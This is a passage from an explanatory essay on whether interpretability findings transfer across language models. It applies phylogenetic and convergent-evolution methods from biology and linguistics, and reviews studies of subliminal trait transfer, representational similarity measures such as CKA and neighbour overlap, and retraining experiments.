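*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific account, in which the student learns a direction in activation space that produces the trait. A direction extracted from one variant of OLMo-3-7B also helped predict another variant's trait-laden text, including its number sequences. This did not hold consistently across unrelated model families. Both results fit the point that related models, unlike separately trained ones, keep similar coordinates.

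If the effect had required shared weights, an investigator could have tested whether two models were related by training one on the other's numbers and checking whether a trait transferred. Tang and colleagues ruled out a strict requirement for shared weights by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They fine-tuned many students on number sequences under different settings and counted the runs in which a student named the target animal with higher probability than every control student did.

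| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

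All the rates were well above chance, so the effect requires neither shared starting weights nor a shared data order. But it was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the students worse at modelling ordinary language. In the OLMo family, sharing a corpus helped slightly more than sharing starting weights, with 48% of runs above every control compared with 37%.

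In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Transfer looks stronger here than in the table, but the student received much more information. Many of the pairs were also different sizes of Pythia, and the others had compatible tokenizers. The training text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities could still include the word "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, removing animal names from the comparison left almost no transfer from the 160-million to the 410-million-parameter Pythia. At least in that pair, most of the preference seems to have come through the animal names.

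Other results for larger models also show a wide gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports no transfer in a test of a skill rather than a preference. A Nemotron student trained on the answers of a Qwen model that was good at counting letters scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

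Shared weights don't guarantee transfer either. Van der Weijden and colleagues used each of three models as both teacher and student, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a strong effect. Its control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of completions, compared with about 78% for the student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured Trump. Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect, and Ministral-8B showed essentially none for animals, actors or politicians. The reason for the difference is unknown, but Tang and colleagues found that the strength of transfer varied widely with the training settings, so Ministral may need different ones.

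Subliminal learning is weak evidence about ancestry. Strong transfer of a trait through number sequences makes a shared base model more likely, but weak transfer is compatible with separate origins, and failed transfer doesn't rule out shared weights. More importantly, a model can inherit a trait from another without copying its weights or training on text about the trait. Two models with different bases may therefore share a finding because one learned from the other's outputs, which a comparison of their weights would miss.

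### Why ten relatives are not ten confirmations

Linguists and anthropologists call the difficulty of counting related cases Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about comparisons between societies. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, illustrates it with the claim that languages with more speakers have more speech sounds. The correlation looks very strong across the world's languages but is weak, and sometimes negative, within any one large region. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds both happen to be concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas, so the thousands of data points largely reflect a few differences between regions.

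Suppose five Qwen models have a certain circuit and split numbers into single digits, and five models from another family do neither. Tokenizer and circuit are perfectly correlated across the ten models, but this is only one comparison between two families, which also differ in their data, training recipes and much else.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that a set of related ones is worth. Let there be $n$ models in families of $m$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two members of the same family, meaning how much more alike they are than two models from different families. If different families are independent, the variance of the overall average is larger by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$ than it would be for $n$ independent models. The effective sample size is therefore

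$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Twelve models in three families of four, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, count as $12/(1 + 3 \times 0.8)$, or about 3.5, independent cases. Testing 100 models in each of the three families would raise the figure only to 3.7, while adding one model from a fourth, unrelated family would add a full case. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 cases.

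The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and researchers would have to estimate it separately for each finding. Fine-tuned versions of a model might be almost identical in how they detect the previous token but quite different in how they refuse harmful requests.

One response is to test only one model per family. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists spent decades refining samples of this kind. Sampling this way discards most of the data, and the remaining languages may still be related in undetected ways. Biologists worked on the same approach until 1985, when Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing differences between relatives instead of the relatives themselves.

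Two sister species share all their history up to the point where they split, so any difference between them must have arisen afterwards. That difference is independent of whatever happened elsewhere in the tree. Felsenstein's independent contrast divides it by the size of difference one would expect:

$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the trait's values in the two species, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances expected to build up along each branch since the split. Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base have truth probes with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.80, and the expected variances are 0.0004 and 0.0005. The contrast is $0.06/0.03 = 2$, so the models differ by twice the standard deviation expected from random drift. The calculation then moves down the tree, using an average of the two values to represent their common ancestor. A tree with six tips yields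 five contrasts.

Contrasts are useful for testing whether two traits are correlated. To find out whether training on more code strengthens a direction, researchers could calculate contrasts for the amount of code and for the direction's strength, then check whether the two sets of contrasts are correlated. This uses every model without counting shared history twice.

The method needs a tree and a rule for how traits change. Felsenstein assumed that a trait drifts up or down at random, with a variance proportional to elapsed time. It's not clear what should count as elapsed time for a model, since a short fine-tuning run with a high learning rate may change it more than a long run with a low rate. Developers also change models on purpose rather than at random. Later versions of the method allow other rules, but researchers still have to choose one.

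### Checking whether a trait follows the family tree

Phylogenetic signal is the tendency of relatives to resemble each other more than they would by chance. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe a simple test for it in continuous traits. Researchers calculate the contrasts, then shuffle the trait values among the tips of the tree many times, recalculating the contrasts each time. If the real contrasts vary less than those in 95% of the shuffles, the signal is statistically significant. The statistic $K$ measures the signal's strength. It equals 1 when relatives are as similar as random drift along the tree would make them, and is lower when they are less similar.

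Many interpretability findings are either present or absent, so they need a different statistic, $D$. It is calculated by adding up the differences between neighbouring branches and comparing the total with two simulated totals. $D$ is about 1 if the trait is scattered at random over the tree and about 0 if it clusters as expected under drift.

A low $D$ would suggest that models have the finding because of their family, whether through copied weights or a shared recipe, while a high $D$ would suggest that it varies independently of ancestry. But $D$ needs more than about 50 cases to be reliable, and most comparisons of circuits cover only a few models. It is also useless for a finding that every tested model has, because there are no differences to add up. Phylogenetic signal therefore can't separate inheritance from convergence for the most interesting candidates for universality.

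### How often evolution reuses the same genes

Evolutionary biologists have measured how quickly similarity in mechanism declines as populations become more distantly related. In *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012) examined how often the same genes were responsible when separate wild populations evolved the same trait. Their literature search was designed to avoid favouring positive results, and 25 of 1,612 papers met their criteria.

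Some of these were mapping studies, in which researchers cross animals or plants that have the trait with ones that lack it, then search the whole genome for the genes responsible. Conte and colleagues measured overlap by adding up, for each gene, the smaller of its contributions in the two lineages. If one gene accounts for all of the change in one species and 60% in another, the overlap is 0.6. The average overlap was 0.32 in mapping studies and 0.55 in candidate-gene studies, in which researchers only check whether a suspected gene is involved. The candidate-gene average is probably higher partly because checking one suspected gene is an easier test to pass, and partly because researchers may not publish when the gene turns out to be irrelevant.

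Reuse was higher among more closely related populations, at about 0.8 for those with the most recent common ancestors. For those that separated earliest, around 100 million years ago, it was about 0.1 in mapping studies and 0.4 in candidate-gene studies. The decline was only modestly statistically significant ($p = 0.04$, one-tailed), and the data are few.

Conte and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that close relatives can draw on the same existing variants. Freshwater sticklebacks, for example, have repeatedly lost their armour plating through the same gene, *Eda*, probably because their marine ancestors already carried the variant. The second is that the rest of the genome diverges with time, and this changes which mutations are useful. Both reasons have rough counterparts in models. Two models may start from the same weights or data, and they may differ in the other components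 a new circuit has to work with.

Even the lower average suggests a narrow set of options. If $n$ genes were equally likely to produce a trait, two lineages would use the same one with probability $1/n$, so a reuse rate of 0.32 corresponds to about three genes. Real genes are not equally likely, and relatedness also raises the rate, so this estimate describes how concentrated evolution was on certain genes rather than how many genes could have produced the trait.

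By analogy with animal evolution, a claim about what a component does should hold across more distantly related models than a claim about how it is built. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (Ord and Summers, 2015) surveyed ten years of reports of repeated evolution in animals. Most involved close relatives. This skew was strongest for body structure, weaker for behaviour and physiology, and weakest where different structures achieve the same function. Biologists may have looked harder among close relatives, which would exaggerate the overall skew, but the difference between kinds of trait is harder to explain that way.

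### One circuit within and across model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, an ICLR 2026 study, compared how Transformers from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, decide which of two numbers is larger. It used interventions on the models' internals as well as observation. Qwen models of different designs and sizes had a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write the signal the task requires. In the other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

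Someone who had tested only Qwen models could have seen several apparent confirmations and concluded that the circuit was universal. If the within-family correlation is close to 1, all those models together provide little more evidence than one model would.

Models of different sizes can't ordinarily be copies of each other, since their weight matrices have different dimensions. So the consistency within Qwen probably comes from a shared corpus, tokenizer, training recipe or design, or from training on each other's outputs. Comparing finished models can't show which of these is responsible.

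*Beyond Patching* (2026) found a similar contrast between two much smaller models. GPT-2 Small concentrates numerical comparison in two attention heads, while Pythia-160M spreads it over five heads and an MLP component near the end of the network. That component also helps match verbs to subjects. These models come from the same two families that seem to use different circuits to identify indirect objects.

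Much as in Conte and colleagues' data, close relatives reuse the same parts, while distant ones often solve the problem differently. The resemblance is loose because nobody has placed enough model families on a common scale of relatedness to draw the equivalent curve. The results are evidence against strong universality, but weak universality could still hold.

### Networks of descent

All these methods are simplest when each model has a single parent, but many models have several. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merged models from their method for this reason. A model may also take its weights from one source, its tokenizer from another and its fine-tuning data from the outputs of a third. Neighbour joining produces a tree for any collection of models, even when some have several parents.

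It helps to trace each kind of relatedness separately and ask which could explain the finding. If two models share a tokenizer but no weights or fine-tuning data, the tokenizer could explain why both treat digits the same way, but it is much less likely to explain why both tend to refuse certain requests.

Languages form networks too, because they borrow from their neighbours. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe a safeguard proposed by the linguist Matthew Dryer, who divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern only if it held in every one. Researchers could similarly require a finding to hold within each of several model families, and be suspicious of a pattern that appears only when they pool the families. Dryer acknowledged that even his safeguard might not be enough, because the whole world could be a single linguistic area.

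That worry applies with more force to large language models. Nearly all of them learn from overlapping collections of web text, which now include text that other models generated, and most use some version of the Transformer. In the example of 12 models, the figure of 3.5 depends on the three families being independent. If models in different families also had a correlation of 0.3 because of shared sources, the 12 would be equivalent to only about 2.1 independent cases, and adding more families could never raise the total above 3.3. Nobody can measure that correlation by comparing existing models, because the comparison would require a language model wholly unrelated to the rest, and none exists.

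## Measuring similarity against a baseline

Researchers who know how two models are related still have to measure how similar the models are inside. The usual measures produce a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.6 means little without knowing what two models with nothing in common would score. Researchers call that score a null baseline. Much of the recent dispute over whether models converge is about which baseline to use and which kind of similarity to count.

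### Two measures and what they ignore

To compare a layer of one model with a layer of another, researchers give both models the same $n$ inputs and record the first model's activations in a matrix $X$ and the second's in a matrix $Y$. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per activation. The two layers can have different widths (numbers of activations) because the measures compare how each model arranges the inputs, without matching one model's activations to the other's.

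The most common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting the mean from every column, researchers calculate

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to think about the same quantity. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, which shows how similar the model makes them. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, so it equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a model's activation space doesn't change its table, which is useful because separately trained models use different coordinates.

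Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. For each input $i$, researchers find the $k$ inputs with the closest activations in each model and count how many of them are the same in both. If that count is $m_i$, the average share of neighbours that the models have in common is

$$\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{nk}$$

If the two nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog" and "horse" in one model but "dog" and "mouse" in the other, "cat" contributes one half.

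The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two models each have a single activation, with these values for six words:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

With $k=1$, every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1. But model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the colours, while model B puts the animals in the middle. This difference lowers CKA, which equals the squared correlation when each model has one activation, to 0.25.

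Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart the neighbours are and everything beyond the nearest $k$. CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so it can miss differences among inputs that lie close together and features that account for little of the variation. For example, two models could have a CKA of 0.9 when only one has a direction for truth. Neither measure shows whether a model uses the information in its activations, or which circuit produced them.

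### Correcting for width and depth

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that representations become more similar as models become more capable, even across architectures and between image and text models. As one piece of evidence, they showed pictures to vision models and gave the matching text to language models. The better a language model was at language, the more its arrangement of the texts resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

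More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that both raise similarity scores by chance. With a limited number of inputs, a wide model has so many activations that some will match the other model's by accident. If two models of width $d$ produced pure noise on $n$ inputs, their CKA would average about $d/(n+d)$, or one half when the width equals the number of inputs. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline, but it still rises with width. For overlap between sets of $k$ nearest neighbours, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

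Gröger and colleagues correct for width by breaking the link between the two models' inputs:

1. Calculate the score $s$ with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input in one model is paired with a random input in the other, and recalculate. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

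A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. With a threshold of 0.65, it becomes zero.

Deeper models can score higher by chance because researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. In simulations with pure noise, the maximum rose with the number of layers. It still rose when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, so they had to correct the maximum itself. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recalculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. They repeat this many times to get a distribution of chance maxima, from which they take the threshold.

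They then repeated Huh and colleagues' test on 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. After correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Video models gave a similar result, although neighbour overlap rose with the language model's ability only for the two larger sizes of video model.

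Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. The case against global convergence is less decisive than the case for local convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is still a weak trend, and a modest real similarity is hard to detect when the chance threshold is already high.

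### Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are

The local measure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* differs from the global ones in a second way. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA also depends on how similar they are numerically. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two differences by building a global measure that ignores distances.

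Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and links each pair that is not already connected, directly or through other links. A tree for $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the six-word example, both trees link cat to dog, car to bus and red to blue. Model A's tree also links dog to car and bus to red, while model B's links bus to cat and dog to red. Three of the five links match, so the score is 0.6.

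You et al. used the same kind of data, the same number of model pairs and the same correction for width and depth. The trees overlapped significantly in all 204 pairs, and the overlap generally grew with model size. They conclude that the convergence of relational structure (which inputs are linked) extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

This measure may not be very global. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may largely explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

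They also tested whether models agree on distances. They kept the same links but gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $\tau$ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau=1$, 39% at $\tau=0.1$ and almost none at $\tau=0.01$.

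Scores fell at nearly the same rate for both measures. At $\tau=0.1$, neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap kept 34.9%. At $\tau=0.01$, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Some decline was inevitable because a stricter rule can only lower the score, so it is more informative that the rise in similarity with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter. The same thing happened with video and text, and with an alternative definition of distance.

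The two groups agree that capable models increasingly share neighbours and that their distances match much less well. They disagree about whether anything global converges, and the answer depends on whether one counts the spanning tree as a global measure.

### Agreement among language models

All of this evidence compares language models with models of images or video. Someone who wants to reuse a finding from one language model in another needs to know how similar language models are to each other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 language models, from older encoder models and versions of GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

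They used representational similarity analysis, which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. To examine local structure, they gave more weight to pairs that lie close together. Their simulation of 20 points in five groups shows that local and global scores can differ widely. Rearranging the groups while keeping the layout within each gave a local score of 1.00 and a global score of 0.14. Shuffling the points within each group while keeping the groups in place gave a local score of −0.16 and a global score of 0.93.

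On ordinary web text, the language models resembled the second case more than the first. The global score was about 0.53. The local score was about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods, each covering 0.5% of the sentences, and about 0.31 for those covering 20%. Part of the gap may come from the method, which keeps pairs that are close in either model. Many of these pairs are close in only one, which lowers the correlation. But a smoother weighting that favours pairs close in both models produced the same pattern.

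Wu and Khosla point out that their question differs from the one behind the Aristotelian result, which seems to show the opposite. They asked whether a given pair of models agrees more about broad layout or fine detail, while Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows as models become more capable. Both results could hold if local agreement is low but rising while global agreement is high and flat.

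Wu and Khosla also looked for properties of language that contribute to the agreement between models. A broad sample of sentences varies in topic, so models might agree only because they all separate sport from cooking. To check this, Wu and Khosla calculated global scores within groups of sentences that shared a property. The score was 0.48 across a varied sample, 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning and 0.52 among prompts for the same task, so the agreement doesn't come only from differences in topic. The score dropped to 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different words and meanings.

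Another test compared one model's distances between intact sentences with a second model's distances between intact and altered sentences. Changes to logical scope, such as which part of a sentence a "not" applies to, reduced agreement much more than changes to syntax, discourse structure or who did what to whom. A large drop shows that the change shifted sentences relative to one another in the second model, but not that the two models represent logical scope in the same way. Replacing sentences with word lists or with nonsense words in grammatical order also lowered agreement, which suggests that models agree most on the kind of text they learned from.

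### Similar representations, different answers

Shuffling gives the score two models would get if their activations were unrelated. Untrained networks give a different baseline, because two networks with random weights have learned nothing but still receive the same inputs and may share an architecture. Prompts with many words in common can end up close together in both. A shuffled baseline doesn't account for this similarity, because shuffling breaks the matching between inputs that the similarity depends on.

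Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used untrained networks as a baseline in a study of 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the analysis covers the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. Usama and Chang recorded activations at the last token of each problem and calculated CKA without correcting for width.

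| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Trained models, layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Trained models, layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Hard problems (0 to 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10 to 14 of 14 models correct) | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |

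The first two rows matter most for judging recurrence. Untrained networks were more similar to each other than trained ones were, and neighbour overlap gave the same order, at 0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that Transformers start out similar because of their shared design, and that training makes them less similar. If so, a CKA of 0.6 between two trained Transformers is not, on its own, evidence that they learned the same things.

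The "decision" in the table is the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct. Models arranged the problems in much the same way before that layer, but not after it. The gap between CKA before and after the decision exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang expect findings about how models process their input to carry over to other models, and findings about reasoning in late layers to carry over less well. The prediction is reasonable, but CKA can't confirm it, because two layers can arrange inputs alike while using different circuits. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

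Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. The difference was large for science questions (0.110) and misconceptions (0.084) but negligible for everyday situations (0.007). It also appeared in a test with two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, where similarity was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. Agreement on the answer doesn't explain the difference, since CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

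The number of problems seems to explain little of the higher CKA on hard problems. Chance CKA is higher with fewer inputs, but there were 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, a difference too small to matter much. In a check on four models without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests), there were more unsolved problems than solved ones, with 173 that no model solved and 100 that all four solved. CKA was still higher on the unsolved problems, at 0.962 compared with 0.827.

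Usama and Chang explain the similarity by diffuse attention. In the six models they examined, attention was spread over more tokens on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. A head that attends to all tokens about equally computes roughly an average of the input, whatever it has learned, so diffuse attention would make models look alike. This evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet tested whether changing the attention changes the similarity.

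In mathematics, the pattern reversed, and models were more alike on the problems they solved. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones. This resembles the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. Usama and Chang proposed their explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing. They predict formal logic will behave like mathematics.

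In the last part of the study, Usama and Chang tested whether models share information about correctness and whether they use it. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model's answer was right, then tested it on another model. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 55% when the labels were shuffled. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so the real gain is about three percentage points, though 78 of the 91 pairs showed some gain. Their description of the method also omits the translation step needed to move a probe between models of different widths.

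They then removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. In a first test, 1.5% changed, but the test was limited because there were only five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test on eight models, with 60 to 100 problems each, 5.5% changed, ranging from 3% to 7% between models. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of a model's answers, but doing so disrupts much more than information about correctness.

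Usama and Chang conclude that models share this information without relying on it. The result would also make sense if the probe detects how difficult a question is. A model might represent difficulty without using it to choose an answer, in which case erasing the signal would leave the answer unchanged. Under either interpretation, the laboratory's truth probe could transfer to a new model without detecting anything that controls the model's behaviour.

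The averages are less reliable than 91 pairs would suggest. The pairs come from only 14 models, including four Qwen and three Gemma models, so the effective sample size is much smaller. All are Transformers. The 800 problems come from four tests that differ in format and subject, and models that separate mathematics from science questions will share that much structure. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs like these need a restricted shuffle, which here would mean swapping problems only within each test.

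### A measure of convergence from biology

A similarity score describes two models at one moment, but convergence means becoming more alike over time. In *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, Speed and Arbuckle (2016) review ways to measure convergence in animals and plants. They warn that some measures confuse it with stasis, in which species are alike because they have all kept an old trait. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are similar for the same reason if both have changed little from it.

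Stayton, in *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution*, proposed a measure that takes the starting point into account:

$$C_1=1-\frac{D_{\text{tip}}}{D_{\max}}$$

$D_{\text{tip}}$ is the distance between two species today, in a space whose axes are traits such as skull length. $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any members of their two lineages, including ancestors. If the lineages were once 10 units apart and are now 4 apart, $C_1$ is 0.6, so evolution has closed 60% of the gap.

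Lineages that drift at random sometimes approach each other, so biologists compare $C_1$ with a null model. They simulate random drift along the same family tree many times and calculate $C_1$ for each simulation. If few of the simulated values are as high as the real one, drift is an unlikely explanation.

The original measure often classed diverging lineages as convergent, because $D_{\max}$ could compare members of the two lineages from different times. Suppose two species descend from an ancestor with a trait value of 0, and one now has a value of 10 and the other 8. They have moved apart, from a distance of 0 to 2. But $D_{\max}$ is 10, the distance between the first species and an early ancestor of the second, so $C_1$ is $1-2/10=0.8$. Species with extreme traits were especially likely to produce this error.

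Biologists later fixed the problem by measuring the distance between the lineages only at matching points in time. In the example, the distance was never larger than it is today, so the revised measure is zero or negative. The revised measure requires a dated family tree, and it works best when the species lived at about the same time.

In *High phenotypic plasticity at the dawn of the eosauropterygian radiation* (2023), Laboury, Scheyer and colleagues applied the revised measures to Triassic marine reptiles. One species, *Wangosaurus brevirostris*, belongs to one group by descent but looks more like members of another. They compared it with its two closest lookalikes, using 1,000 simulations of random drift, and found significant convergence with both. A second method, based on the angle between species in trait space, confirmed convergence with only one of them. The result depended partly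 on the method, even with measured skeletons and a dated evolutionary tree.

### Applying the measure to trained networks

The figures from Usama and Chang allow a rough version of this calculation. Take the distance between two networks to be one minus their CKA, with the untrained networks as the ancestors and the trained models as today's species. The distance was $1-0.864=0.136$ at the start and $1-0.612=0.388$ at the end. The revised measure is then

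$$1-\frac{0.388}{0.136}\approx-1.85$$

The value is negative, so there is no sign of convergence. A positive value would mean that the networks had become more alike. Stayton's original version would give zero, because the largest recorded distance is the final one. Neighbour overlap also gives a negative value, about −0.38.

This is only an illustration, because the figures are averages over 91 pairs and cover only two points in time. If the models first moved far apart and then partly came back together, the distance between them would have peaked partway through training, and the measure could be positive. Researchers could use saved checkpoints to find out, an advantage over biologists, who have to reconstruct most ancestors from living species. One minus CKA is also a crude distance, and the chance baseline may differ between trained and untrained networks.

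There is no obvious null model for how networks diverge during training. In biology, random drift plausibly describes how a skeleton changes without selection, but training changes weights in a consistent direction from the first step. One candidate would be a set of networks trained for just as long on text with its words scrambled, to see whether they move apart as much as networks trained on real text.

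A negative value is compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is about whether more capable models are more alike than less capable ones. Trained models could all be less similar to each other than untrained ones are, while the most capable are still the most alike. A negative value is also compatible with convergence on a particular mechanism. The untrained networks resembled each other before they had any circuits for language, so two models could develop the same circuit during training while their overall similarity fell.

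## Retraining under changed conditions to find the cause

Finished models usually differ in many ways. If a Llama model and a Mamba model represent numbers in the same way, the cause could be their training data, their tokenizers or something about numbers themselves. Researchers can narrow this down by training new models from scratch, changing only one possible cause at a time, and checking whether the same representation appears. If it disappears when they change the data but remains when they change the architecture, that is good evidence that it comes from the data.

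### Two replays in biology

Biologists call this kind of experiment a replay, after Gould's image of rewinding the tape of life. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes the usual laboratory version, in which several populations evolve separately under the same conditions. In one experiment, 115 populations of *E. coli* bacteria adapted to a higher temperature, and all of them came to survive and reproduce better than their ancestor. Together they acquired more than 1,000 mutations, most of which seemed to affect one of two molecular pathways. The outcome was therefore repeatable for growth, fairly repeatable for pathways and much less repeatable for individual mutations.

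Two other replays varied the starting point, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) produced 60 lineages with six different histories from a single clone of a virus that infects tobacco and related plants. Some lineages spent 15 rounds of infection in one plant species, while others alternated between species. All 60 then spent another 15 rounds in tobacco.

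A lineage's infectivity and virulence before the shared phase did not predict the same traits afterwards, except for infectivity in one of the four host species. But 68 of the 94 earlier mutations were still present, and the lineages' sequences had moved further apart. Bedhomme and colleagues concluded that history strongly affected the virus's genes but had little effect on what the virus did.

Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, studied a family of animal proteins that help control cell death. They used two human proteins and four reconstructed ancient ones. Three of the six had to lose the ability to bind a molecule called NOXA, and the other three had to gain it. Each protein evolved in four separate runs.

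Of the 100 amino-acid changes that became common in at least one run, 73 appeared in only one. On average, two runs from the same protein differed in 78% of their changes, and two runs from different proteins under the same selection differed in 92%. Xie and colleagues attribute the 78% to chance and the increase to contingency, the lasting effect of each protein's earlier history.

The two experiments disagree mostly because one emphasises function and the other sequence. Function was repeatable in the protein experiment too, where all 24 runs achieved the required binding, and sequences diverged in both experiments. But a protein's history could also affect what it did later. Xie and colleagues took human MCL-1 and two evolved proteins with a different ancestry, all of which bound both NOXA and a second molecule, BID. When they selected all three to bind only NOXA, MCL-1 adapted and the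 other two died out.

Xie and colleagues needed several runs from each of several starting points to distinguish the effects of history from those of chance. Likewise, if researchers train only one neural network under each condition, a difference between two conditions may come from the random seed.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) ran a version of the virus experiment on small neural networks that classify handwritten digits. Two networks started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

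In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal representations of the images still differed, with an average CKA of about 0.86 across two layers, and they classified about 3% of test images differently. In a longer test with five pairs, the difference had not shrunk after 50,000 further updates, when CKA averaged 0.81. But new probes trained on 500 labelled examples per digit worked almost equally well on both networks.

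As with the virus, the networks came to behave alike while their internals still reflected their histories. But Mutlu ran each history only once per starting network, so some of the difference may come from training's sensitivity to any change in the order of examples. Repeated runs with the same history could test this.

### The periodic pattern in number embeddings

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates why so many language models represent numbers with the same periodic pattern. It is the most thorough retraining study of a shared representation in language models.

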